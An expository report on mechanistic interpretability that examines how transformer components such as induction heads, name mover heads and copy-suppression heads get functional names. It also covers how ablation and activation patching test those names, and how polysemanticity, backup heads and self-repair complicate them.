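# Naming the Parts of a Language Model by What They Do, When One Part Serves Several Abilities

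## Transformer components and the experiments done on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers often name parts after what they seem to do. The best-known example is the "induction head", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the score of the word that followed it. If a text begins "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat" appears again, an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next. Other researchers have since written of "math heads" and of "theory-of-mind parameters", weights that supposedly serve reasoning about what other people believe.

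A *functional name* describes what a part of a model does rather than where it sits. Researchers test such names by interfering with the part and measuring what the model can no longer do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares its own indirect methods to those of neuroscientists, who learn about a brain region partly from patients with an injury to it. Such an injury rarely takes away exactly one ability, and likewise, removing a named part of a language model often harms abilities that the name does not cover.

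### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the GPT, Gemini and Claude models as examples, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. For example, "Ralph" may be a single token after a space but split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph.

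For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers), which then passes through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers say that a part "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a learned matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector. Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

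A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward block). With x for the stream as it enters the layer:

x′ = x + (output of head 1) + (output of head 2) + … 

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

*Attention heads* move information from one token position to another. The rest of the model processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144. A head's computation has two halves that can be studied separately. The QK half (for query and key) determines which positions the head reads from. It scores the current position i against every position j up to and including i, then converts the scores into weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The OV half (for output and value) determines what the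 head copies from those positions. It multiplies xⱼ, the content of the stream at position j, by a matrix W, which selects some of the information and determines the form in which it arrives at position i. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼW. Two heads can attend to the same name in a sentence but copy different information about it, such as which name it is or where it appears.

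An MLP block contains *neurons*, usually about four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron measures how well the stream matches a learned pattern, passes the match through a non-linear function, and uses the resulting number to scale a learned output vector. The block then adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adopts the view that a neuron is a pattern detector paired with a contribution that it makes when the pattern occurs.

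In this report, a *component* is any part of a model studied as a unit: an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, a direction in activation space, or a set of weights. Weights are numbers learned in training and fixed afterward, while activations are the numbers a component produces on a particular input.

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix U, the unembedding, and so obtains a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are *logits*, and a standard function, softmax, converts them into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando and colleagues show by multiplying it out:

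logits = (token vector)·U + Σ (head output)·U + Σ (MLP output)·U

Each attention head and MLP block adds its own term to the residual stream. Deleting a component removes its term, but the model still runs from bottom to top and produces a full set of scores. If each stage instead overwrote the output of the previous one, removing a stage would leave the next without its input, and experiments that remove one part at a time would be far harder to interpret.

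Although components add their outputs to the stream, the effect of each one depends on the others, for two reasons. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each block and again before the unembedding, so how much a head's vector changes the logits depends on how large everything else in the stream is. Later components also read the altered stream, so removing a head in layer 3 may change what a head in layer 9 writes, even though the later head's weights stay the same. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, count both effects among the reasons why the assumption of independent components frequently fails.

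*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes models that keep the transformer layout but divide the feed-forward blocks into many "experts", only some of which run on a given token, and widen the residual stream into several parallel streams that mix as they pass through the model. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) report in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly, so they trained a 781-million-parameter multi-stream model to adapt the methods to it. Most of the evidence about functional names comes from models with the older single-stream design.

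### A running example: who gets the drink?

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". A model can get this right with a simple rule: find the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that carry out this *indirect-object task*. They chose the task because it is a real piece of language use with a rule a person can write down. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

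Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive logit difference means that the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. Softmax makes the ratio of the two probabilities equal to e raised to the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

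The logit difference suits the additive structure because the components' direct effects on it add up. Up to layer normalisation, each effect is the component's output vector multiplied by the difference between Mary's and John's columns of U. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out a second advantage. A component that makes any name more likely raises both logits equally and cancels out, which leaves only the components that help to choose between the names. However, damage that only lowers John's logit raises the difference just as help for Mary would, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

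### Removing a component and transplanting an activation

Research in this field relies mostly on two kinds of experiment. One is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt, replaces the component's output with another value, such as zero, and measures how much the result changes.

*Activation patching* copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. For example, an experimenter might run a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, store the output of one head, then run the original sentence with the stored output in place of that head's own. If the logit difference shifts towards John, the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

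Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between ablation and activation patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on it reflect several facts, including that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that a location should come next. Ablating a component impairs the model's output if the component matters for any of these facts. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language instead. The second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can detect, and the result doesn't support claims about prompts unlike those tested.

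Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a refined form of patching and traced the task to 26 attention heads in seven classes, each named for its function. A set of components and their connections is a *circuit* if it produces one behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, add the usual test that the set on its own should closely match the whole model's performance on a narrow task.

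The circuit follows the rule above fairly closely. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. *Induction heads*, which depend on *previous token heads* in earlier layers, provide much the same signal by a different route. At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, John) read this signal and turn the attention of the *name mover heads* away from John. The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two classes fit the rule less well. *Negative name mover heads*, which later researchers renamed, lower the right answer's score, and *backup name mover heads* take over the copying when an experimenter ablates the regular ones.

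When Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside their 26-head circuit, the logit difference stayed at 87 per cent of its normal value. That is a strong result for so few heads, but they left the MLP blocks running. In a side experiment, the model could no longer do the task once they removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer. The circuit describes how information about names moves through the model, but it leaves much of the underlying computation unexplained.

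Four years later, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, still treat patching as a central tool of the field and this circuit as a reference case. They used the circuit to test an assumption that the additive picture encourages, that patching a head has the same effect on the logit difference even if a head further upstream has changed. Patching one head at a time cannot test this in general, so they changed two together. With a name mover's output held fixed, altering an S-inhibition head changed the name mover's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. Adding up separate contributions therefore seems a fair approximation for this pair of heads. Kadu and colleagues call the finding exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive, and one well-studied connection in a small model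 is weak evidence that the approximation holds elsewhere.

### What counts as a capability

Functional names refer to abilities, and an ability must be defined before anyone can show that it has declined. Older work on software testing, such as *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022), treats a capability as a detailed specification of expected behaviour and uses a failure rate to measure how well a model meets it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability more formally as a measurable behaviour whose score on a metric, averaged over a chosen distribution of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline despite small rewordings. Here, *capability* means performance on a chosen set of tests.

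GPT-2 small is almost perfect at the indirect-object task on the measure that Wang and colleagues used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which scores each prompt as right or wrong, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model. Most of the gap probably arises because ranking Mary above John is easier than naming Mary outright. In the 2022 experiments, the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, so a word that is neither name could still rank first.

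A change in the sentences can matter as much as a change in the scoring. Wang and colleagues inserted a second mention of the right name between the trip to the store and the gift, such as a remark that Mary was having a good day. Both names then occur twice, so the rule of discarding the repeated one no longer works. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name first in 23.4 per cent of cases. An extra mention of John in the same place did no harm. A reader would call all of these one ability, but an experimenter who ablates a head and reports that "indirect-object identification" survived has shown only that it survived on one of these sets of sentences, with one scoring method.

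Induction heads are named for completing repeated patterns. Olsson and colleagues define them by that behaviour on random sequences of tokens, but also find that the same heads seem to take part in much more abstract pattern matching. In the indirect-object circuit, the heads serve a different purpose, giving the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". Someone who ablated them to study pattern completion could well find that the model had also become worse at choosing between Mary and John. It would then be unclear whether the fault lay in the name, the experiment, or the idea that one part has one job.

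## What a functional name claims

The name "induction head" isn't necessarily wrong because such a head also helps to choose between Mary and John. It depends on what the name claimed, and the names in use claim very different things. Most of them fall into four kinds:

- *Operation names* describe a computation, such as the induction head's matching and copying.
- *Role names* describe a part in one task, as with the name mover heads of the indirect-object circuit.
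- *Ability names* describe the tests on which a model does worse without the component, as with "math heads".
- *Trigger names* describe the input that makes a component respond. Researchers often label neurons this way, and a head that mostly attends between place names might become a "place head".

### How far each kind of name reaches

An operation name lets a researcher predict what a head will do on untested text. The induction rule holds whatever the matching tokens are, even in the random sequences that Olsson and colleagues used, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

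*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives some evidence on which names for heads apply across datasets. It studies prompts that demonstrate a task with worked examples, such as film reviews that each end in "positive" or "negative". For each of seven datasets, the study listed the top 3 per cent of heads of each of several types, then compared the lists. Induction heads and heads that gather the possible labels from the examples tended to be the same across datasets. Heads that use the new question to determine its label overlapped less, so a name for them is more likely to apply only to the dataset on which they were identified.

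A role name gives little information about what a part does outside the task it was named for. "Name mover", read strictly, does not cover what those heads do when the model processes a recipe or a computer program. Readers may mistake the role for a general function.

An ability name can apply beyond the data used to choose the parts it describes. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 100 school word problems from the GSM8K dataset to pick five "math heads" out of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Setting the outputs of those five heads to zero lowered accuracy by 40.6 percentage points on the full dataset and by 60.2 points on a separate set of plain arithmetic questions that the search had never used.

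The label "math" still doesn't specify what the five heads do with numbers, so it leaves unclear whether they matter for reading a date or a timetable. An earlier study of arithmetic found that in a sum such as 23 + 58, one of the heads tends to attend to the 23 and another to the 58. Removing just these two lowers the model's GSM8K score by 35 points. Their role in picking out the numbers to be added is a better guide than the word "math" to where else they might matter.

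Researchers can also name a head for the subject of a test when the head actually handles the test's format. In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found single heads whose removal brought the model close to random guessing on both a test of hazardous knowledge and MMLU, a broad academic exam. They called these "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads rather than "knowledge heads" because the two tests share a format and the heads may serve that. Even this name may be too broad, since one of the benchmarks in the average that held steady, ARC Challenge, also consists of multiple-choice science questions. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) uses wider labels, assigning heads in Llama 3.1 8B to eight "cognitive functions". Wider labels make it harder to say which new text would test them fairly.

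A trigger name lets a reader predict where a part will be active, but little else. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what an attention head does across ordinary text, and tries it on Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. For one head in the middle layers, the lists of tokens it attends from and to are mostly places. Someone who called it a "place head" would be roughly right about where it is active, but could not predict which of two places it would attend to.

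### From observation to name

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes how most heads get their names. Researchers choose a task or a set of inputs, find the heads that matter there, often by ablation, and name them after the task or after their attention pattern. The paper objects that the result is a dictionary of separate labels, which hides how the heads relate to one another. Written out, the reasoning behind each entry runs:

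1. On these examples, the component behaves in a certain way.
2. The examples are representative of the text that the model handles.
3. Nothing else that the component does matters.
4. Therefore, behaving in this way is its function.

Experiments usually test only the first premise, and even that can fail, because several descriptions may fit the same examples. For instance, Wang and colleagues could not tell what kind of position the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on.

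Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) returned to the question in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few *features*, directions that each respond to one recognisable property. Based on these features, the signal seemed to record whether the repeated name had come before or after the "and" in "Mary and John".

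To check this without the tool, they replaced the outputs of the two attention layers that contain the induction heads, at the second "John", with outputs from altered sentences. One set of sentences had different names and extra filler text, so every position changed, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The logit difference kept 93 per cent of its value, on a scale where zero-ablating the same outputs gives 0 per cent. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the figure fell to 43 per cent. So "position" fairly described what the original sentences showed but was a poor guide to new ones.

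### Induction, literal and fuzzy

Induction heads are named after inductive reasoning, which here means expecting B to follow A because it did before. Olsson and colleagues admit that earlier work used the name loosely, for heads in "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together." Their own definition requires that, on repeated random tokens, a head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (*prefix matching*) and that its output raises that token's logit (*copying*).

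With this definition, anyone can check whether a head qualifies. But random tokens resemble almost nothing a model normally reads, so the premise about representative examples is hard to accept. Olsson and colleagues therefore searched a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters for heads that pass the test and also do something more interesting.

One such head helps with translation. As the model works through a German sentence, the head attends to the word in the English or French version that comes next in meaning. On random tokens, it puts 85 per cent of its attention where prefix matching requires. Its copying score is only 0.20, against 0.89 for a head that copies literally, so it looks like a marginal case on the copying half of the definition.

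Another head handles made-up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At each colon, about 65 per cent of its attention goes to earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a more general search for similar items. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when its input is raw tokens and match more abstractly when earlier layers have added more abstract information to the stream.

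Luger and colleagues examined one of these "fuzzy" induction heads, which works on poetry. At the end of the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. They broke the head's attention score down into pairs of features. The strongest pair matched an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The output half of the head then copied the line break, just as in literal induction, predicting that the new line ends after "gleam". Only the QK half, which determines where the head attends, matches loosely. Other fuzzy heads in the same model match words across languages, opposites, corresponding items in two lists, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

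Literal induction heads also differ from one another. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that one of them, head 5.1, mostly responds to matches of at least two tokens. When they altered real examples so that only one token still matched, its average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the average for the other head, 5.5, was still 0.43. Someone who knows only that a component is an induction head can predict fairly well what it will do after finding a match, but not what counts as a match, which could be one token, two tokens, a meaning or a rhyme.

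### Negative heads and copy suppression

It is strange that training would produce "negative name mover heads", which work against the right answer. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that do the opposite of induction, making the token that would continue a repetition less likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed that one rule explains both behaviors. They studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7) on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the model's training data.

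Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the indirect-object task, the name mover heads predict "Mary", which also appears earlier in the text, so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" too. This makes the correct answer less likely, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

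McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head affected most, and 80 per cent of the sample fitted this account. They also found the rule in the head's weights. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

To find out how much of the head's work the rule covers, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to predict next, and only the part of that output that lowers the same token's logit. Then they compared two distances:

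share explained = 1 − (distance with only copy suppression left) / (distance with the head's direct effect removed)

Each distance is an average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from their normal values. The share was 76.9 per cent overall and 88.1 per cent among the predictions that changed most when the head was removed.

Copy suppression explains about 77% of the head's direct effect on the logits, and few names in this field have such a figure behind them. The figure weighs each case by the size of the effect, so it does not mean that the head suppresses copies on 77 occasions out of 100. The direct effect is most of the head's influence on the model's loss, but it does not include how later layers use the head's output. The copy-suppression rule also does not specify how strongly the head will act in a given context. About a quarter of the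 direct effect remains unexplained, and some of it could come from a different function.

"Negative name mover" was accurate about the sentences on which Wang and colleagues found the head, but those sentences were unrepresentative. The general rule explains both why the head lowers "Mary" there and what it does elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component which seems to run an algorithm for one task may follow a more general pattern. They also describe the name "calibration head", which they did not adopt. It would have been defensible, because GPT-2 small goes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident without the head's direct effect, but they thought this change might be a by-product of suppressing copies. Ablation alone can't show which effect is the head's function and which is a by-product.

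### Controlled sentences and ordinary text

The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends between places presents the opposite difficulty, because its rule works on test sentences but is hard to see in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues noticed that in a passage about basketball it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. They suspected that the head attends to things that do not belong, and wrote sentences to test this. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played there.

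They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The weights are consistent with this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, but the head's projections reverse the relation, so a country's query matches its own cities poorly. They call this behaviour *same-set suppression*.

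In ordinary text, the rule was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in a single region with no odd one out. In one example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage described a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features into the stream at that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

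So some of the puzzling examples may follow the rule in features that can't be seen from the text alone. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. A success rate of 98 per cent on sentences built to fit a rule is good evidence that the rule is real, but we can infer very little from it about how much of the head's ordinary work the rule describes.

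### Several functions, or one with too narrow a name

When a head does more than its name suggests, it may have one function that the name describes too narrowly, as was largely true of head 10.7, or it may be *polysemantic*, meaning that it does two or more unrelated things. Luger and colleagues re-examined two heads that earlier studies had named after a task. One seems to have a single, broader function, and the other seems to be polysemantic.

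The "line width" head, in an early layer, helps measure the length of the current line of text by attending from each line break to the previous one. HeadVis revealed two more behaviours. The tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. The head also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours account for most of what Luger and colleagues saw the head do.

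The head's internal activations form three separate clusters, one for each behaviour. This counts against uniting the behaviours under a single rule, even though in each case the head attends to where the current line, number or word began. Such a rule also fails to predict what Luger and colleagues found when they tried one year after another in a fixed sentence. The head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986, but not for later years. They had not seen this limit in the attention patterns or the feature analysis, so even an otherwise correct description of one behaviour can be wrong about when it occurs.

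In the examples on which it is most active, the "answer selection" head finds content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it just before the model needs it. These examples include a text that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions, even though the head had seemed to pick out the correct option in such questions. Its activations form one continuous cloud.

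Luger and colleagues also passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. They found other markers of relevant content, which the head treats alike even though they are nearly unrelated to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. The same check on the line width head's year behaviour found only features about years.

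The researchers' best guess is that the answer selection head has a single function, but they are not fully convinced, with reason. "Relevant content" is so broad that it could describe what almost any attention head attends to, and they concede that they have no description precise enough to test. A more direct test of polysemanticity would split a head into several, each with one behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this for the line width head.

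This distinction affects what to expect from an ablation. If the answer selection head has one general function, removing it should also harm sentiment classification and dialogue, and a better name would have let readers predict that. Removing the line width head should also harm the handling of years, but readers couldn't predict that from any refinement of the phrase "line width". That head needs several names, or it needs to be divided into smaller units that can each have one.

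Researchers knew of polysemantic heads before 2026. Kissane and colleagues cite a 2023 case, a head in a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks. Its discoverers sorted about five million rows of its attention, drawn from 5,000 training prompts, and found that it performed induction in some places, attended to the previous token in others, and tracked indentation in computer code. When they disabled its attention at the relevant position, the share of prompts on which the model ranked the right token first fell from 93 to 25 per cent for induction, from 100 to 4 per cent for indentation, and from 100 to 80 per cent for previous-token prompts.

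Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate how common heads with several tasks are. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, they took the ten features it contributed to most and judged by eye whether those features belonged together. The features did so for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 per cent of the heads perform at least two tasks. They checked one head, 10.2, by ablation. Removing it did more damage than removing any other head in its layer on two artificial datasets, one about copying digits from earlier in a text and the other about completing web addresses.

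The 90 per cent figure is probably the least secure number here. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that a person looking at ten features can miss a sufficiently abstract pattern. The answer selection head, for example, might well have been counted as polysemantic, because its features for multiple choice and for sentiment never occur together. On the other hand, ten related features do not prove that a head has no other use, and the features come from an imperfect tool. Still, the estimate makes it unsafe to assume by default that a head has only one function.

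### Wishful mnemonics

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against "wishful mnemonics", names that describe part of a program by what its programmer hopes it will do. Programs of the time stored statements such as "happiness is a state of mind" as links between labelled nodes, and the nodes contained nothing but their labels. *Truly Part of You*, a later essay, quotes McDermott's test, which is to replace the suggestive names with meaningless symbols and see whether the programmer still admires the system. For example, if STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the program holds only the statement that happiness is a G1073.

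Every head already has a number, which can serve as the meaningless symbol. If the math heads go back to being L16H21, L15H13 and three others, all that remains is a list of drops in accuracy and a description of where two of them attend. If the copy-suppression head goes back to being 10.7, the rule about predicted tokens remains, and it still describes what the head will do with most words in the vocabulary. Ability names therefore do poorly on this test, and operation names do fairly well. Unlike McDermott's nodes in 1976, which were empty, a head has weights and behaviour that anyone can check its name against.

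The best defence of naming components before anyone fully understands them is that a name is a working hypothesis, and even a wrong one can be useful. The name "negative name mover" identified a head worth studying and a fact about it that needed explaining. The answer selection head shows why a definite hypothesis helps. Luger and colleagues say that with a written description they could check every example against it, and that without one they can only observe that the examples so far look alike. But a name tends to outlast its hypothesis. Luger and colleagues still call one head the line width head after showing that it also joins up years and split words.

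## Necessity: what removing a component shows

Many functional names, such as "math heads", rest on ablation. An experiment of this kind measures *necessity*, which is the drop in a score when a component is removed:

necessity = (score of the intact model) − (score of the model with the component ablated)

The score may be accuracy, a logit difference or anything else that an experimenter can average over a set of prompts. Necessity in this field is a matter of degree, unlike in logic, where a necessary condition is one without which a thing cannot happen. The measured degree depends on the prompts, the scoring method and what the experimenter substitutes for the component's output.

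### What to put in the component's place

The simplest method is *zero ablation*, in which the experimenter replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros and lets every later layer recompute from the altered stream. This removes everything the component adds, including anything it adds on every prompt. A name mover head, for instance, may always add a signal that a name comes next, whichever name it is. Wang and colleagues point out that later layers may have come to depend on such a constant during training, which makes zero an arbitrary value rather than a neutral one. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

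*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set determines what is removed. Every sentence in the indirect-object task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also took a separate average for each template to keep the grammar intact. But the average of a head's outputs for "Mary", "John" and many other names may be a vector that the head never produces for a real sentence.

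*Resampling ablation* avoids that problem by replacing the component's output with its output on another prompt, chosen at random. The replacement is a vector the model actually produces, but for a different text. A head that should pass on "Mary" might pass on "Alice", while the rest of the residual stream still reflects a sentence about Mary.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which replacing a component's output can do harm. *Deletion* removes the information that the component carried about the prompt. *Spoofing* adds false information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant vector that does the least damage on the task, which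 they find by starting from the mean output and improving it by gradient descent. They call this *optimal ablation*.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. None of the four replacements carries information about the prompt, so they attribute the extra damage from the other three methods to spoofing. If they are right, the zeros themselves caused most of the damage measured by zero ablation. Still, optimal ablation gives only a lower limit on a component's importance. If a head wrote the same indispensable vector on every prompt, the best constant would be that vector, and the head would appear not to matter.

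The ablation method also affects which components appear important. Li and Janson's standard was to replace a component's output with its output when the names in the sentence are changed, which alters little except the information the task needs. The ranking of components by optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking by this standard, compared with 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

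In an informal experiment on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, zero ablation and mean ablation gave contradictory results about which head drives a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zero-ablating head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, and zero-ablating head 6 cut it by 12 per cent, so head 3 looked like the source. Under mean ablation, the activation rose by 7 and 1 per cent respectively, and no head in the layer appeared to drive the feature. Ablating head 6 cut the activation of a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30 per cent under both methods. That result is more credible because it doesn't depend on which method is used.

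### Two heads that can each do the job

Even with a good replacement, a small drop can be misleading. Suppose that a model scores 10 on some task thanks to heads A and B, and 0 without them. The drop in score depends on how the two heads combine:

| How the heads combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both are required | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Their effects add | 5 | 5 | 10 |

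If either head is enough, an experimenter who removes one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. If both are required, each seems responsible for the whole ability, and the two separate drops in performance add up to twice the drop from removing both. Removing both gives the same result in all three cases, so telling them apart also requires removing each head alone. Real cases can also fall in between. Olsson and colleagues suggest that an MLP layer might normally use two heads but work reasonably well with one.

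*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates, and looks for them in the indirect-object circuit. The inputs to an AND gate almost always came from heads with different functions. OR gates usually joined functions in nearby layers, so those layers are a sensible place to look for a substitute.

This problem dates back to early work on head ablation. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model, one at a time in 2019 and found that most contributed little. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The model still did well when they removed any single block after the first, but it failed when they removed all of those blocks together. The blocks may be able to replace one another, or each may make a small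 contribution and the losses add up.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-studied substitutes are the backup name mover heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name mover heads of GPT-2 small. The logit difference on their sentences fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

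To check that the backups were responsible for the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but held the backups' outputs at their normal values. This cost a further 0.57 of the logit difference. They also turned the idea into a search method, which ablates each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows:

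growth = (effect of ablating the head once the name movers are gone) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. With ranking by ordinary single ablation, the figure was 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

*Self-repair* is the general term for later components compensating for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious cause of such backup behavior.

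In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They start from a head's *direct effect*, the amount that its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. Then:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many late-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution, so an experimenter can't correct for it by adding a fixed percentage to every drop.

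Part of the repair needs no other head or neuron. Layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

If a logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.51 − 0.2 = 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens with resampling, 99 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. They estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of the self-repair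 of direct effects.

Copy suppression accounts for another part of the self-repair. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 and a similar head suppress it less, which offsets some of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in this case to these two heads. They found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

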